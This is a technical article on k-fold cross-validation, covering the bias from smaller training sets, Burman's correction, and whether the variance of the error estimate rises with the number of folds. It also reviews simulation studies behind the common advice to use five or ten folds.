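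For the ten numbers in five folds, the k-fold estimate was 25.1 and the final model's fitting error was 20.6. When tested on all ten numbers, the five fold models have average squared errors of 21.6, 20.85, 20.6, 20.85 and 21.6, and the mean of these errors is 21.1. The corrected estimate is therefore 25.1 + 20.6 - 21.1 = 24.6.

The same result can be written in a way that shows why the correction works:

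corrected estimate = fitting error of the final model + (m/n) × average gap

The gap for each fold is the model's error on the held-out observations minus its error on the observations used to fit it. In the example, these errors average 25.1 and 20.1, so the average gap is 5. This is how much the fitting error understates the true error for models fitted to eight observations. The understatement should be smaller for a model fitted to all ten, so the method multiplies the gap by 8/10 and adds the result, 4, to that model's fitting error of 20.6, which gives an estimate of 24.6.

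Arlot proves that multiplying by m/n makes the corrected estimate unbiased for every n and k if the expected gap is inversely proportional to the sample size. The sample mean meets this condition, because its expected gap is 2σ²/n. The corrected estimate therefore averages 22 over many samples of ten, although the estimate from a single sample can still be as far off as 24.6.

For regression, the condition holds only approximately. In the example with five predictors, the correction reduces the bias from 38 to 8.6 per cent with two folds, from 7 to 1.6 per cent with five and from 3 to 0.7 per cent with ten. So corrected 5-fold cross-validation is less biased than uncorrected 10-fold and requires fitting half as many fold models.

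Burman tested the correction by fitting a straight line to data from a curved relation, in 40,000 simulated data sets. With 12 observations, the expected error was 2.57, and the uncorrected bias was 0.78 with two folds, 0.14 with five and 0.06 with leave-one-out. The correction reduced the bias to 0.16 with two folds and 0.01 with five. With 24 observations, it reduced the two-fold bias from 0.25 to 0.02. Burman recommended using the correction routinely unless k is large, and avoiding two folds even with the correction.

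However, the difference between the 5-fold estimate from 12 observations and the true error had a standard deviation of 1.54, about eleven times the estimate's bias. The correction reduced this standard deviation only to 1.44. For a single short record, removing a bias of a few per cent does little to make the estimate reliable. The correction matters more when a forecaster averages results over many stations or countries, since averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias.

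### Later corrections

For some methods, the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/n. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, studied linear classifiers chosen to minimise a weighted misclassification rate directly. Their gap shrinks in proportion to n^(-2/3), so Huang multiplies it by (m/n)^(2/3) instead of m/n. When it is not known how fast the gap shrinks, Huang suggests the square root of m/n as a compromise. With ten folds, the remaining bias should then be at most about 5 per cent of the bias of the fitting error, provided the gap shrinks no faster than 1/n.

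In Huang's simulations, with 100 to 500 cases in each of two classes, ordinary 10-fold cross-validation already estimated the overall error with negligible bias. The new method mainly improved the precision of the estimated error rate within each class. This suggests that a correction adds little to 10-fold cross-validation when each model has only a few parameters and at least 200 cases.

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, studied a much wider class of methods, in which removing one of t training observations changes the loss on any case by at most C/t, where C is a constant. Training on m observations instead of n then changes the loss by at most C × log(k/(k-1)), which is 0.69C for two folds, 0.22C for five and 0.11C for ten. This limit does not fall as n grows. They also constructed a regression problem for each sample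 size in which the error of the k-fold estimate comes close to the limit, so this kind of stability alone cannot guarantee a small bias. For Burman's corrected estimate, they proved a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Their examples are deliberately extreme. In the regressions above, each additional observation lowers the expected error by an amount roughly proportional to 1/t², much less than the C/t that the assumption allows. The bias therefore vanishes for these models as the record gets longer.

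Aghbalou and colleagues also tested the correction on eight public data sets. They reserved a third of each for testing and used the rest to choose the penalty of a support vector machine, a method that fits a flexible function while penalising its complexity. They tried about 1,000 penalties with three, four and five folds. The table shows the chosen model's test loss, measured as squared error for the first four data sets and as hinge loss, a measure of classification error, for the others.

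| Data set | Cases | 3 folds, ordinary | 3 folds, corrected | 5 folds, ordinary | 5 folds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 414 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Fish toxicity | 906 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 146.9 | 126.5 | 137.1 | 123.6 |
| Radar returns | 351 | 0.454 | 0.414 | 0.477 | 0.464 |
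| Audit risk | 777 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Raisin varieties | 900 | 0.470 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.419 |
| Biodegradability | 1,055 | 0.361 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.357 |

The model chosen with the corrected version had lower test loss in all 24 comparisons, including those with four folds, but in 20 of them the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation reported for the ordinary version's loss. The results are also not independent, because those for different k share the same data. The experiment measured how good the chosen models were, not how biased the estimates were, so it is stronger evidence that the correction helps in choosing a penalty than that it helps in estimating error.

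### When the bias changes the choice of model

The bias grows with the number of parameters, so it usually penalises flexible models more than simple ones and can change their ranking. Cross-validation in effect selects the best model for training sets of m observations, which may be simpler than the best model for all n.

For example, suppose that the five predictors in the regression with 30 observations together account for a fifth of the variance of the outcome. Ignoring them and predicting the mean has an expected error of 1.25σ²(1 + 1/m). The table gives the average error estimate for each model in units of σ².

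| Number of folds | Mean only | Regression | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.733 | Mean |
| 5 | 1.302 | 1.348 | Mean |
| 10 | 1.296 | 1.296 | Neither |
| 30 (leave-one-out) | 1.293 | 1.270 | Regression |
| True error at n = 30 | 1.292 | 1.258 | Regression |

The two learning curves cross at 27 observations. With 30 observations, 5-fold cross-validation fits each model to only 24, so on average it gives the mean a lower error than the regression, even though the regression would forecast better when fitted to all 30. Burman's correction changes the average estimates to 1.292 for the mean and 1.278 for the regression, which puts the models in the right order. In any one data set, random variation could still reverse that order.

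The same bias can affect the choice of a penalty. Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, to the measure of fit. *Ridge Regression* (2019) shows that cross-validation tends to select too large a λ and proposes a correction that requires no unknown quantities. If the measure of fit is the average squared error, the best λ is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the forecaster can multiply the selected value by (k-1)/k. If the measure is the sum of squared errors, as in some software, the best λ hardly depends on n and needs no adjustment.

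A slight bias towards simple models sometimes helps. Arlot treats cross-validation as adding a penalty for complexity to the fitting error. For models like the sample mean, the k-fold penalty is 1 + 1/(2(k-1)) times the one that would make the estimate unbiased, or 1.5 times with two folds, 1.125 with five and 1.056 with ten. In a simulated regression problem, the best choices came from a penalty 1.12 times the unbiased one, almost exactly the five-fold penalty. Arlot tentatively suggests that a slightly larger penalty makes chance less likely to favour a badly overfitted model. The results of Aghbalou and colleagues favour the less biased estimate, so reducing the bias improves the choice in some cases but not all. Arlot's argument for a smaller k also assumes that the variance stays the same when k changes, which may not be true.

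## Does the variance of the estimate rise with the number of folds?

Whether the variance rises with the number of folds depends on the model. If removing one observation changes a model's predictions only slightly, as with a mean or a least-squares regression, the variance of the error estimate hardly depends on k and is usually smallest with leave-one-out. If removing one observation can flip a prediction, more folds can make the variance much larger. Overlap between training sets does not account for either result, although leave-one-out is usually said to tend towards a higher variance because its training sets overlap more.

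### The textbook argument

James, Witten, Hastie and Tibshirani give that explanation in their 2013 textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, quoted by Brash Equilibrium on the question-and-answer site Cross Validated. Leave-one-out fits its n models to almost identical data, so their results are highly correlated. With fewer folds, the training sets overlap less and the results are less correlated. Since "the mean of many highly correlated quantities has higher variance", James and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out tends to have higher variance than k-fold. They therefore treat the choice of k as a trade-off between bias and variance, and recommend five or ten folds. The Stanford course notes *K-fold cross-validation* and the online teaching notes *Resampling methods (6)* repeat the argument.

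Training sets do overlap more as the number of folds rises, but it does not follow that the variance of the estimate rises too. Any two training sets in k-fold cross-validation share a fraction (k-2)/(k-1) of their observations, which is zero with two folds, 75 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten.

### Fold variances and covariances

When the folds are equal in size, the error estimate is the mean of k fold averages, each of which is the average loss in one fold. Let the fold variance be the variance of one fold average, and the fold covariance the covariance between two of them. Then

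variance of the estimate = (1/k) × fold variance + ((k-1)/k) × fold covariance

If ρ is the correlation between two fold averages, this is the same as

variance of the estimate = (fold variance / k) × [1 + (k-1)ρ]

The textbook argument is only about ρ, but k also affects the other terms. Each fold average covers n/k test cases, so the fold variance rises roughly in proportion to k, and the first factor, the fold variance divided by k, stays about the same. The second factor contains (k-1)ρ because more folds make more pairs of folds. The variance of the estimate therefore rises with k only if (k-1)ρ rises, and more overlap between the training sets does not guarantee that ρ rises.

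The mean of ten numbers shows this. If the numbers come from a normal distribution with variance 20, every term has an exact value.

| Folds | Overlap of two training sets | Fold variance | Fold covariance | ρ | (k-1)ρ | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 256 | 128 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 192 |
| 5 | 75% | 512 | 19.5 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 118 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 89% | 988 | 12.2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 110 |

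The correlation between the folds' average errors is highest with two folds, although the two training sets share no data. Each half of the data trains the model that predicts the other half, so if the halves happen to have very different means, both average errors are high. With ten folds, each held-out number is only one of nine in each of the other training sets, so it has little effect on the other predictions.

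### What the theory says for smooth models

Burman derived a large-sample approximation for the variance of the difference between his corrected estimate and the error of the fitted model:

variance ≈ c₁/n + (k/(k-1)) × c₂/n² + c₃/n²

The constants depend on the model and the data, and c₁ and c₂ are positive. The number of folds appears only in a term that falls as 1/n² and gets smaller as k rises. If a forecaster fits a straight line to a relation that is truly linear, and both the predictor and the errors are normal, then c₁ is 2σ⁴, c₂ is 16σ⁴ and c₃ is zero, where σ² is the noise variance. In this case, with 24 observations, the formula gives a variance 24 per cent higher with two folds than with leave-one-out, 5 per cent higher with five and 2 per cent higher with ten.

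Burman expected the uncorrected estimate to have a larger variance than the corrected one but could not prove it in general. In his simulations with 12 observations, the standard deviation of the difference between the uncorrected estimate and the true error fell from 2.66 with two folds to 1.41 with leave-one-out.

Afendras and Markatou looked for the number of folds that minimises the variance when the model is a sample mean. Their approximation has a similar form:

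variance ≈ a/n + (k/(k-1)) × b/n²

If b is positive, leave-one-out has the smallest variance. If b is zero or negative, the best choice is the smallest number of folds that divides n evenly, which is two when n is even. The sign of b depends on the loss and sometimes on the distribution of the data. Under squared error, b is 4σ⁴, where σ² is now the variance of the observations, so leave-one-out has the smallest variance for any distribution.

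They also conclude that the choice matters little. For normal data, their formula puts the variance of 2-fold cross-validation only 7 per cent above that of leave-one-out with 24 observations, and the variance of 5-fold less than 1 per cent above it with 50. But the approximation omits other terms of order 1/n², the same order as the term that contains k. The exact variance for normal data is

(2σ⁴/n²) × [n + 3 + 6/(k-1) + 4/(k-1)² + 1/(k-1)³]

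This gives differences of 39 per cent and 3 per cent instead of 7 and 1. Afendras and Markatou are therefore right about the direction, but they understate the disadvantage of using very few folds. With five or more folds and at least 50 observations, the disadvantage is small by either formula.

### Why the overlap cancels out

O'Connell and Speiser proved the most general result of this kind. The leading term of their variance formula for k-fold cross-validation, (A + B + 2C)/n, does not contain k. They say it is misleading to claim that overlapping training sets raise the variance.

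Overlap between training sets makes held-out losses correlated. Two losses have a covariance of about B/m² for each training observation that their models share, plus C/m for each of the two observations that helps train the other's model. But the textbook argument considers only pairs of observations in different folds. Two observations in the same fold are predicted by the same model, so their training sets overlap completely, and these pairs become rarer as k rises.

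With two folds, about half of all pairs of observations are in the same fold. Each of these pairs has a covariance of 2B/n from shared training data, and the other pairs have none, so the average is B/n. With five folds, about a fifth of the pairs are in the same fold and have a covariance of 1.25B/n, while the rest have 0.94B/n, so the average is again B/n. With more folds, the training sets for different folds overlap more, but fewer pairs are in the same fold, and these two changes offset each other. The part involving C averages 2C/n for every k.

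Smaller terms determine which k has the lowest variance. O'Connell and Speiser divide the total variance into sampling variance and split noise. Sampling variance is how much the estimate would vary across data sets if the forecaster averaged it over every possible division into folds. Split noise is the extra variance from using one random division. Leave-one-out has no split noise because there is only one way to put each observation in its own fold.

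| Folds | Sampling variance | Split noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 5 | 112.5 | 5.6 | 118.1 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 109.7 | 0 | 109.7 |

These are the exact values for the mean of ten normal observations with variance 20. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation could remove the split noise of 5.6, but the remaining variance of 112.5 would still be slightly higher than that of leave-one-out.

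### The conditions for these results

The result that k drops out of the leading term rests on three main conditions:

- The observations are independent and identically distributed, the division into folds does not depend on their values, and the fitted model does not depend on the order of its training data.
- The variance from joint effects shrinks faster than 1/n. A joint effect is the part of the estimate that depends on a combination of observations and not on each one separately.
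- As the training set grows, the influence of a single observation settles to a limit that is the same for every k.

O'Connell and Speiser show that the second condition holds for many models fitted by minimising a smooth criterion, and for smoothing methods with a fixed bandwidth. The third can fail if the forecaster sets a tuning parameter from the full sample size. For example, if a ridge penalty is set in proportion to n and left unchanged for the smaller training sets, it is stronger per observation when k is small, so the fold models differ systematically with k.

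For leave-one-out to have the smallest variance, the joint effects of three or more observations must also shrink faster than 1/n², and the effects of pairs must converge to limits that do not depend on k. The variance due to single observations must also not rise as the training set grows. This last condition usually holds, because an unusual observation has more influence on a small training set than on a large one.

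O'Connell and Speiser constructed an exception, though they regard such cases as unusual. A forecaster predicts the probability of an event by averaging its observed frequency with 0.75, and scores the prediction by squared error. If the true probability is between 0.417 and 0.5, training on more observations slightly increases the variance of the error estimate in large samples, so leave-one-out is no longer best.

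If the number of fits is fixed, a single run with as many folds as possible gives the error estimate its lowest variance, provided one more condition holds. With twenty fits, for example, one run of 20-fold cross-validation would give a lower variance than four runs of 5-fold. Burman found the same for his corrected estimate, although he described the difference as rather small. The condition concerns how the different joint effects of two observations are correlated. It can fail for overconfident forecasts, such as a rule that gives a probability of less than about 3 per cent to an event that happens 10 per cent of the time.

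These results apply to losses averaged over observations. For the C statistic, each run of ordinary k-fold compares only about 1/k of the pairs of cases and non-cases. Part of the noise from random splitting therefore grows with k, and an intermediate number of folds can be best.

### Ten coin flips

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, analysed the majority rule, for which more folds do increase the variance. The rule ignores all predictors and forecasts whichever of two categories is more common in the training data, or a fixed category if there is a tie.

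The cross-validation estimate can be judged by its mean squared error, measured against the true error of the model fitted to all n observations. The benchmark is the mean squared error of an estimate made by testing that same model on n fresh cases. When the outcomes are fair coin flips, every forecast has a one-half chance of being wrong, so the benchmark is 1/(4n), or 0.025 for ten flips.

Fair coins also remove two possible sources of disagreement with the earlier results. The true error is 50 per cent however many flips are used for training, so the smaller training sets cause no bias. The error of the fitted model and the expected errors at sizes m and n are therefore equal, so it makes no difference which of them is being estimated, and the mean squared error equals the variance.

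Suppose ten flips of a fair coin give five heads and five tails, and a rule forecasts whichever outcome is more common in the training data. When leave-one-out holds out a head, the other nine flips contain four heads and five tails, so the rule forecasts tails and is wrong. When it holds out a tail, the rule forecasts heads and is wrong again. The estimated error is therefore 100 per cent, although the true error is 50 per cent.

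| Split of the ten flips | Probability | Leave-one-out estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.246 | 100% |
| 6–4 | 0.410 | 40% |
| 7–3 | 0.234 | 30% |
| 8–2 | 0.088 | 20% |
| 9–1 | 0.020 | 10% |
| 10–0 | 0.002 | 0% |

The leave-one-out estimates average 50 per cent, so they are unbiased, but their mean squared error is 0.087, about 3.5 times that of an estimate from ten fresh cases. Ties account for 0.062 of the 0.087. The fitting error is 50 per cent when there is a tie and otherwise equals the share of the rarer outcome, so its mean squared error here is 0.025, lower than that of leave-one-out.

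The errors are correlated because two held-out flips can determine each other's forecasts. This happens when the other eight flips split 4–4, which has a probability of 0.273. If the two held-out flips then match, both forecasts are right, and otherwise both are wrong. The losses are therefore perfectly correlated, with a covariance of 0.25. For any other split of the eight flips, the losses are uncorrelated. The fold covariance is therefore 0.273 × 0.25 = 0.068, and the variance of the estimate is 0.25/10 + 0.9 × 0.068 = 0.087.

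Fewer folds make the ties less harmful. If the forecaster divides five heads and five tails at random into two halves, there is a 79 per cent chance that one half has three heads and the other has two. The estimated error is then 60 per cent instead of 100. The exact formula of Nachum and colleagues gives these results for ten flips:

| Folds | ρ | (k-1)ρ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
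| 5 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.052 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 0.27 | 2.46 | 0.087 |
| Ten fresh cases | | | 0.025 |

Here the variance rises with the number of folds, as the textbook says, but for a different reason. The correlation between folds is highest with two folds, as it was for the mean. It falls as folds are added, but too slowly to offset the growing number of pairs.

Nachum and colleagues proved that, for the majority rule on fair coin flips, the mean squared error of the k-fold estimate grows in proportion to √k/n. In large samples two folds are best, with a mean squared error 1.64 times that of a test on n fresh cases. For 100 flips, the root mean squared error is about 6 percentage points with two folds, 8 with ten and 15 with leave-one-out, compared with 5 for a test on 100 fresh cases.

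### How far the √k/n result extends

The same paper extends this result to every rule that minimises the number of errors on its training data, as long as there is at least one case for which the rule could make two different forecasts. The proof uses a distribution in which every observation has the predictor values of one such case and a coin flip decides the outcome. The predictors then carry no information, so a rule that minimises training errors has to forecast the more common outcome, as the majority rule does, although the two may break ties differently.

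The worst-case mean squared error of any such rule is therefore at least of order √k/n. If the number of folds grows with the sample, as in leave-one-out, cross-validation cannot guarantee the error of order 1/n that a fresh test set would give. If k stays fixed at five or ten, the result does not rule out an error of that order.

This lower bound applies to 0-1 loss and to the least favourable distribution. It does not show that leave-one-out performs badly on typical data or in regression scored by squared error.

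An earlier paper, *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025), constructs a rule that does even worse. The rule's forecast switches between two categories each time the number of ones in the training data passes another multiple of the square root of the fold size. With three or more large folds, the correlation ρ between fold averages is then about 0.17, and adding folds does not lower it. Since (k-1)ρ grows in proportion to k, the mean squared error is of order k/n, the same order as for a single held-out fold. No forecaster would use this rule, but it shows how little cross-validation can gain from averaging over folds.

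That paper also contains an example in which more folds are better. The task is to learn an exact linear formula in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, and this takes about as many observations as there are predictors. If all n observations are enough but the m in each training set are not, the fold models are usually wrong even though the final model is usually right, so the error estimate is far too high. Leave-one-out reduces this risk by keeping m as close to n as possible. This example concerns bias from smaller training sets rather than variance, but together the two examples show that no single k is best for all models.

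### How stability explains the difference

The coin-flip results cannot be explained by stability alone, if a model is called stable, as it often is, when removing some observations rarely changes its predictions. Removing one of ten flips changes the majority forecast with a probability of 12 per cent, and removing five changes it with a probability of 25 per cent. The rule is therefore less stable with two folds than with ten, yet the 2-fold estimate has half the mean squared error. Nachum and colleagues point out that error bounds based on this kind of stability therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of k on the majority rule.

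The variance depends more on how much holding out an observation changes the forecast for it. For a sample mean, holding out an observation moves the prediction away from it by only 1/(n-1) of its distance from the mean. For the majority rule, holding out one coin flip usually doesn't change the forecast, but when heads and tails are tied, the forecast is wrong for every held-out flip.

The majority rule breaks the second of O'Connell and Speiser's conditions, on joint effects. Knowing that one held-out flip was heads does not help predict whether its forecast will be right, because the forecast depends on the other nine flips. The fitted model's true error is always 50 per cent, so it does not depend on any training flip. With nine training flips, A, B and C are therefore all zero, and so is the leading term of the variance. The actual variance of 0.087 comes entirely from joint effects.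 It is never less than 1/(4n), so it does not shrink faster than 1/n, which the condition requires. The flips are still independent, and the rule does not depend on their order.

With the same ten flips, changing the forecast and the loss can reverse the effect of k. Suppose the forecaster uses the share of heads in the training data as the predicted probability of heads and scores it by squared error. If the flips split 5–5, leave-one-out predicts a 4/9 probability of heads when a head is held out and 5/9 when a tail is held out. The estimated error is 0.309, while the true error of a forecast of one half is 0.25.

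| Folds | Variance, majority forecast with 0-1 loss | Variance, probability forecast with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0120 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.0026 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 0.087 | 0.0017 |

For the majority forecast, leave-one-out has about twice the variance of 2-fold cross-validation. For the probability forecast it has about a seventh.

The majority rule also becomes much more stable when one outcome is clearly more common. With 30 flips, the chance of an exact tie is 14 per cent for a fair coin, but only 0.02 per cent for a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. With the second coin, the rule almost always forecasts heads. Nachum and colleagues note that if a rule always makes the same forecast, its error estimate has variance p(1-p)/n for every k, where p is the rule's true error rate. Large jumps are therefore mainly a concern when the data barely favour one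 forecast over another.

If the observations are independent, variance is no reason to avoid leave-one-out when predicting amounts with a simple regression and scoring them by squared error. This is less clear for nearest-neighbour rules, decision trees and procedures that select a few predictors from many, because one observation can change a prediction abruptly. O'Connell and Speiser also warn that joint effects can be large when a prediction depends on only a few training observations.

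For such methods, repeating k-fold with fewer folds can help, because it averages over many different training sets. Averaging the coin-flip estimate over all 126 ways of dividing ten flips into two halves lowers its mean squared error from 0.043 to 0.022, slightly below that of an estimate from ten fresh cases. Averaging over all divisions into five folds lowers it only from 0.052 to 0.046. Two folds do well here partly because training on five flips instead of ten does not change the true error. With most models, halving the training set would change it, and the resulting bias could easily outweigh the lower variance.

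## Where does the advice to use five or ten folds come from, and does it hold for small samples?

The advice to use five or ten folds comes mainly from experiments between 1984 and 1995, and much of that work studied how to choose a model rather than how to estimate its error. For small samples, five or ten folds are still a sensible default when the model is unstable, as decision trees are. For a simple regression on 30 observations, leave-one-out estimates the error at least as well and takes seconds.

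Ten folds were already in use before the best-known comparisons. Kohavi (1995) reports in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* that Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone chose ten folds for CART, their 1984 program for building decision trees, and found the results satisfactory for choosing the right tree. Five and ten are still the most common choices, although Nachum and colleagues noted in 2026 that nobody has a principled method for choosing k.

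### Choosing predictors for a regression

Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, simulated a forecaster with 40 candidate predictors and only 60 or 160 cases. Between 0 and 21 of the predictors had a real effect, and whenever any did, they together accounted for three quarters of the outcome's variance. The forecaster started with all 40 predictors, removed them one at a time and used cross-validation to choose among the resulting models. Breiman and Spector repeated the removal within every training set and simulated at least 500 data sets for each setting.

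The table shows the chosen models' prediction errors on new cases when there were 60 cases and normally distributed predictors. The errors are in units of the noise variance, so a perfect model would score 1. The last column shows the error the forecaster could have achieved by choosing the model using 60 fresh cases.

| Predictors with a real effect | Chosen by leave-one-out | Chosen by ten folds | Chosen by a fresh test set |
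|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| 15 | 1.78 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 21 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.70 |

Ten folds led to better models in all five settings, but only by 2 to 5 per cent. With skewed predictors, ten folds did better in four settings and tied in the fifth. Choosing a small model mattered far more than the number of folds, since keeping all 40 predictors gave an error of about 3.

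Cross-validation with five folds selected models about as well as with ten. In a separate set of simulations, for example, the selected models had an error of 1.48 with five folds and 1.51 with ten when there were 60 cases and nine real effects. Two folds were impossible with 60 cases, because 30 training cases cannot determine 40 coefficients. With 160 cases, using two folds tended to produce models that were too small.

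For estimating error, however, leave-one-out had little bias and a low root mean squared error across the whole sequence of models, while ten folds overstated the error of the larger models when there were 60 cases. Breiman and Spector explain that the choice of model depends only on the shape of the estimated error curve near its minimum, so a method can estimate errors worse overall and still choose better models.

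The bias itself may have helped, because it made large models look worse and so discouraged overfitting. Burman's correction removes most of this bias and improved the estimates for the larger models, but it led to worse choices of model. With nine real effects, the error of the chosen models rose from 1.48 to 1.56. This agrees with Arlot's suggestion that a slightly excessive penalty for complexity can be useful, but not with the experiments of Aghbalou and colleagues, in which the correction improved the choice of a penalty. The results may differ because removing predictors one at a time from a list of 40 offers many more chances to overfit than setting a single penalty.

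### Classifying cases

Kohavi's paper is the usual source for the claim that ten folds are better than leave-one-out even when there is enough computing power for either. Kohavi ran two methods more than half a million times in total. C4.5 builds decision trees, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each predictor as if the predictors were independent within each category. The data were six real datasets with more than 500 cases each, on subjects such as soybean diseases and vehicle shapes, and one artificial dataset with random labels.

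For each dataset, Kohavi drew 50 random samples, applied cross-validation to each and measured the fitted classifier's actual accuracy on the remaining cases. At the sample sizes he used, more data still improved the classifiers, so bias in the cross-validation estimates could appear. He varied the number of folds from two up to the number of cases in the sample (leave-one-out).

Cross-validation with two or five folds underestimated accuracy, ten folds gave reasonably good estimates, and twenty gave almost unbiased ones. Stratified folds reduced the bias. For the vehicle data, they raised the estimated accuracy by 2.8 percentage points with two folds and 1.9 with five.

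The variance was high with two folds for both methods. With leave-one-out, it was also high for C4.5 on three of the seven data sets. Kohavi therefore recommended stratified 10-fold cross-validation for choosing a model, even when there is enough computing power for more folds.

The case against leave-one-out therefore rests on one unstable method and fewer than half of the data sets. A standard deviation calculated from 50 samples is also uncertain by roughly 10 per cent, so small differences between values of k mean little. Kohavi also reasons that the variance is the same for every k if leaving out a fold does not change a classifier's predictions, which limits the conclusion further.

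### Samples of 10 to 100 cases

Martin and Hirschberg tested much smaller samples, with sizes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100. They used populations in which the best possible classifier would be wrong between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the time, and drew 100 samples for each of the 40 combinations of size and population. The classifier was a linear rule that separated two groups by a single cut-off on one measurement.

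The table gives the results from the 1996 revision of Martin and Hirschberg, in percentage points. The root mean squared error measures the typical distance between the estimated and true error rates of the classifier fitted to the whole sample.

| Folds | Bias, one division | Root mean squared error, one division | Root mean squared error, average of 100 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 9.46 | 6.81 |
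| 5 | 0.32 | 8.20 | 7.01 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 7.96 | 7.59 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 8.05 | 8.05 |

When the data are divided into folds only once, only two-fold cross-validation is clearly worse. The other three results differ by at most 0.24 points, and their margins of error of about ±0.18 points overlap. The comparison slightly understates any difference between ten folds and leave-one-out, because the two are identical for the samples of ten observations.

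Martin and Hirschberg also tried nearest-neighbour rules on samples of the same sizes, and decision trees on simulated contact-lens prescriptions. Ten folds and leave-one-out again had about the same bias and precision. The result for trees is weak evidence against Kohavi's finding for C4.5, because they drew only six samples per setting in the main experiments. They recommended ten folds because the results matched those of leave-one-out with less computing, but that reason no longer applies when the computing takes seconds.

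### Later simulations

Vasilopoulos and Matthews (2024), in *Cross-validation Optimal Fold-Number for Model Selection*, compared values of k for samples of 100 to 1,000 observations. They simulated an outcome that depended on five of 100 predictors and fitted least-squares regressions with the right five predictors, too few, too many or irrelevant ones. They also tried the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some to zero. Each comparison used 1,000 simulations, with k equal to 2, 10, 20 and so on.

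For least squares and the lasso, both the squared bias and the variance fell as k rose from two, then levelled off. This contradicts the textbook trade-off and agrees with the theory for smooth models. But Vasilopoulos and Matthews did not try five folds, so their results show little about the choice between five and ten. Their formula also measures bias relative to the error of the true model, so the bias reported for the other models appears to include some real extra error.

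In the smallest samples, the number of folds had little effect on how often cross-validation identified the right model. With 100 observations and least squares, the true model had the lowest estimated error in a little over a third of the simulations, whatever k was. With 1,000 observations, the share rose from roughly 93 to 98 per cent as k increased. For the lasso, cross-validation chose the model less reliably once k passed a certain point. This fits Breiman and Spector's finding that the best k for choosing a model can be lower than the best k for estimating its error.

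Vasilopoulos and Matthews also propose √(2n) as the best number of folds, which would be 14 for 100 observations and about 8 for 30. This rule is not an experimental result. They assumed that the share of correct choices follows the curve

share = Bk + C + D/k

and drew a straight line between the curve's ends, at k = 2 and k = n. They then took the point on the curve furthest from the line as the point of diminishing returns. B and C don't affect where that point lies, because they add the same straight line to both the curve and the chord. The size of D does not matter either, because it only stretches the gap between them. The answer is therefore √(2n) for any data that follow such a curve.

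Few simulations from 2025 and 2026 seem to vary k for samples of fewer than 100 observations. O'Connell and Speiser, for example, measured variances for samples of 250 to 1,000. The most direct evidence for small samples therefore still comes from Martin and Hirschberg and from Burman's simulations with 12 and 24 observations, in which leave-one-out had the least bias and the smallest spread.

Exact calculations can fill part of the gap. Suppose the model is the mean of 30 independent observations from a normal distribution with variance σ², scored by squared error. The error estimate has these properties:

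| Folds | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008σ² | 0.278σ² |
| 10 | 0.004σ² | 0.274σ² |
| 30 (leave-one-out) | 0.001σ² | 0.272σ² |

Leave-one-out is best on both counts, but by too little for a forecaster to notice. The small number of observations causes nearly all of the uncertainty.

### Which reasons for stopping at ten still apply?

The argument for stopping at ten folds is that more folds take more computing, reduce the bias of the error estimate only slightly, and can increase its variance when the model is unstable. With 30 observations and a fit that takes one second, only the possible increase in variance is a strong reason to stop at ten.

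Computing time was a serious obstacle in 1992. After about 50 hours on a Cray supercomputer, Breiman and Spector were halfway through their simulations and had nearly used up their budget. They finished on 25 networked workstations, mostly at night. One of these machines took 7.7 seconds to remove the 40 predictors one at a time. At that speed, leave-one-out on 160 cases would have taken about 20 minutes for each of 500 data sets. They tested leave-one-out only on the samples of 60.

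With 30 observations and one second per fit, five folds take 5 seconds, ten take 10 and leave-one-out takes 30. The cost matters again if the forecaster also tunes the model within each training set. Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as

number of fits = outer folds × (inner folds × number of settings + 1)

With 20 settings to compare, ten folds at both levels require 2,010 fits, or 34 minutes. Leave-one-out at both levels requires 17,430 fits, or almost five hours, which is inconvenient but feasible overnight. If each fit took a minute, leave-one-out would take 12 days.

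The single-fit shortcut for leave-one-out in least squares does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the predictors stay the same when an observation is left out. Breiman and Spector tested the shortcut on models whose predictors they had chosen from the same data. With 60 cases and nine real effects, it selected 14.6 predictors on average, while the best model in the sequence had 4.1. The models it selected had an error of 2.31, compared with 1.48 for those selected by ten-fold cross-validation. The shortcut is safe for a regression if the forecaster fixed the predictors in advance.

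The small further fall in bias is a reason to stop adding folds only if more folds have a drawback. With 30 observations, going from ten folds to leave-one-out increases each training set from 27 observations to 29. In the earlier regression examples, this reduced the bias from 3 to 1 per cent with five predictors and from 10 to 3 per cent with 12, and the latter reduction is well worth 20 seconds of computing.

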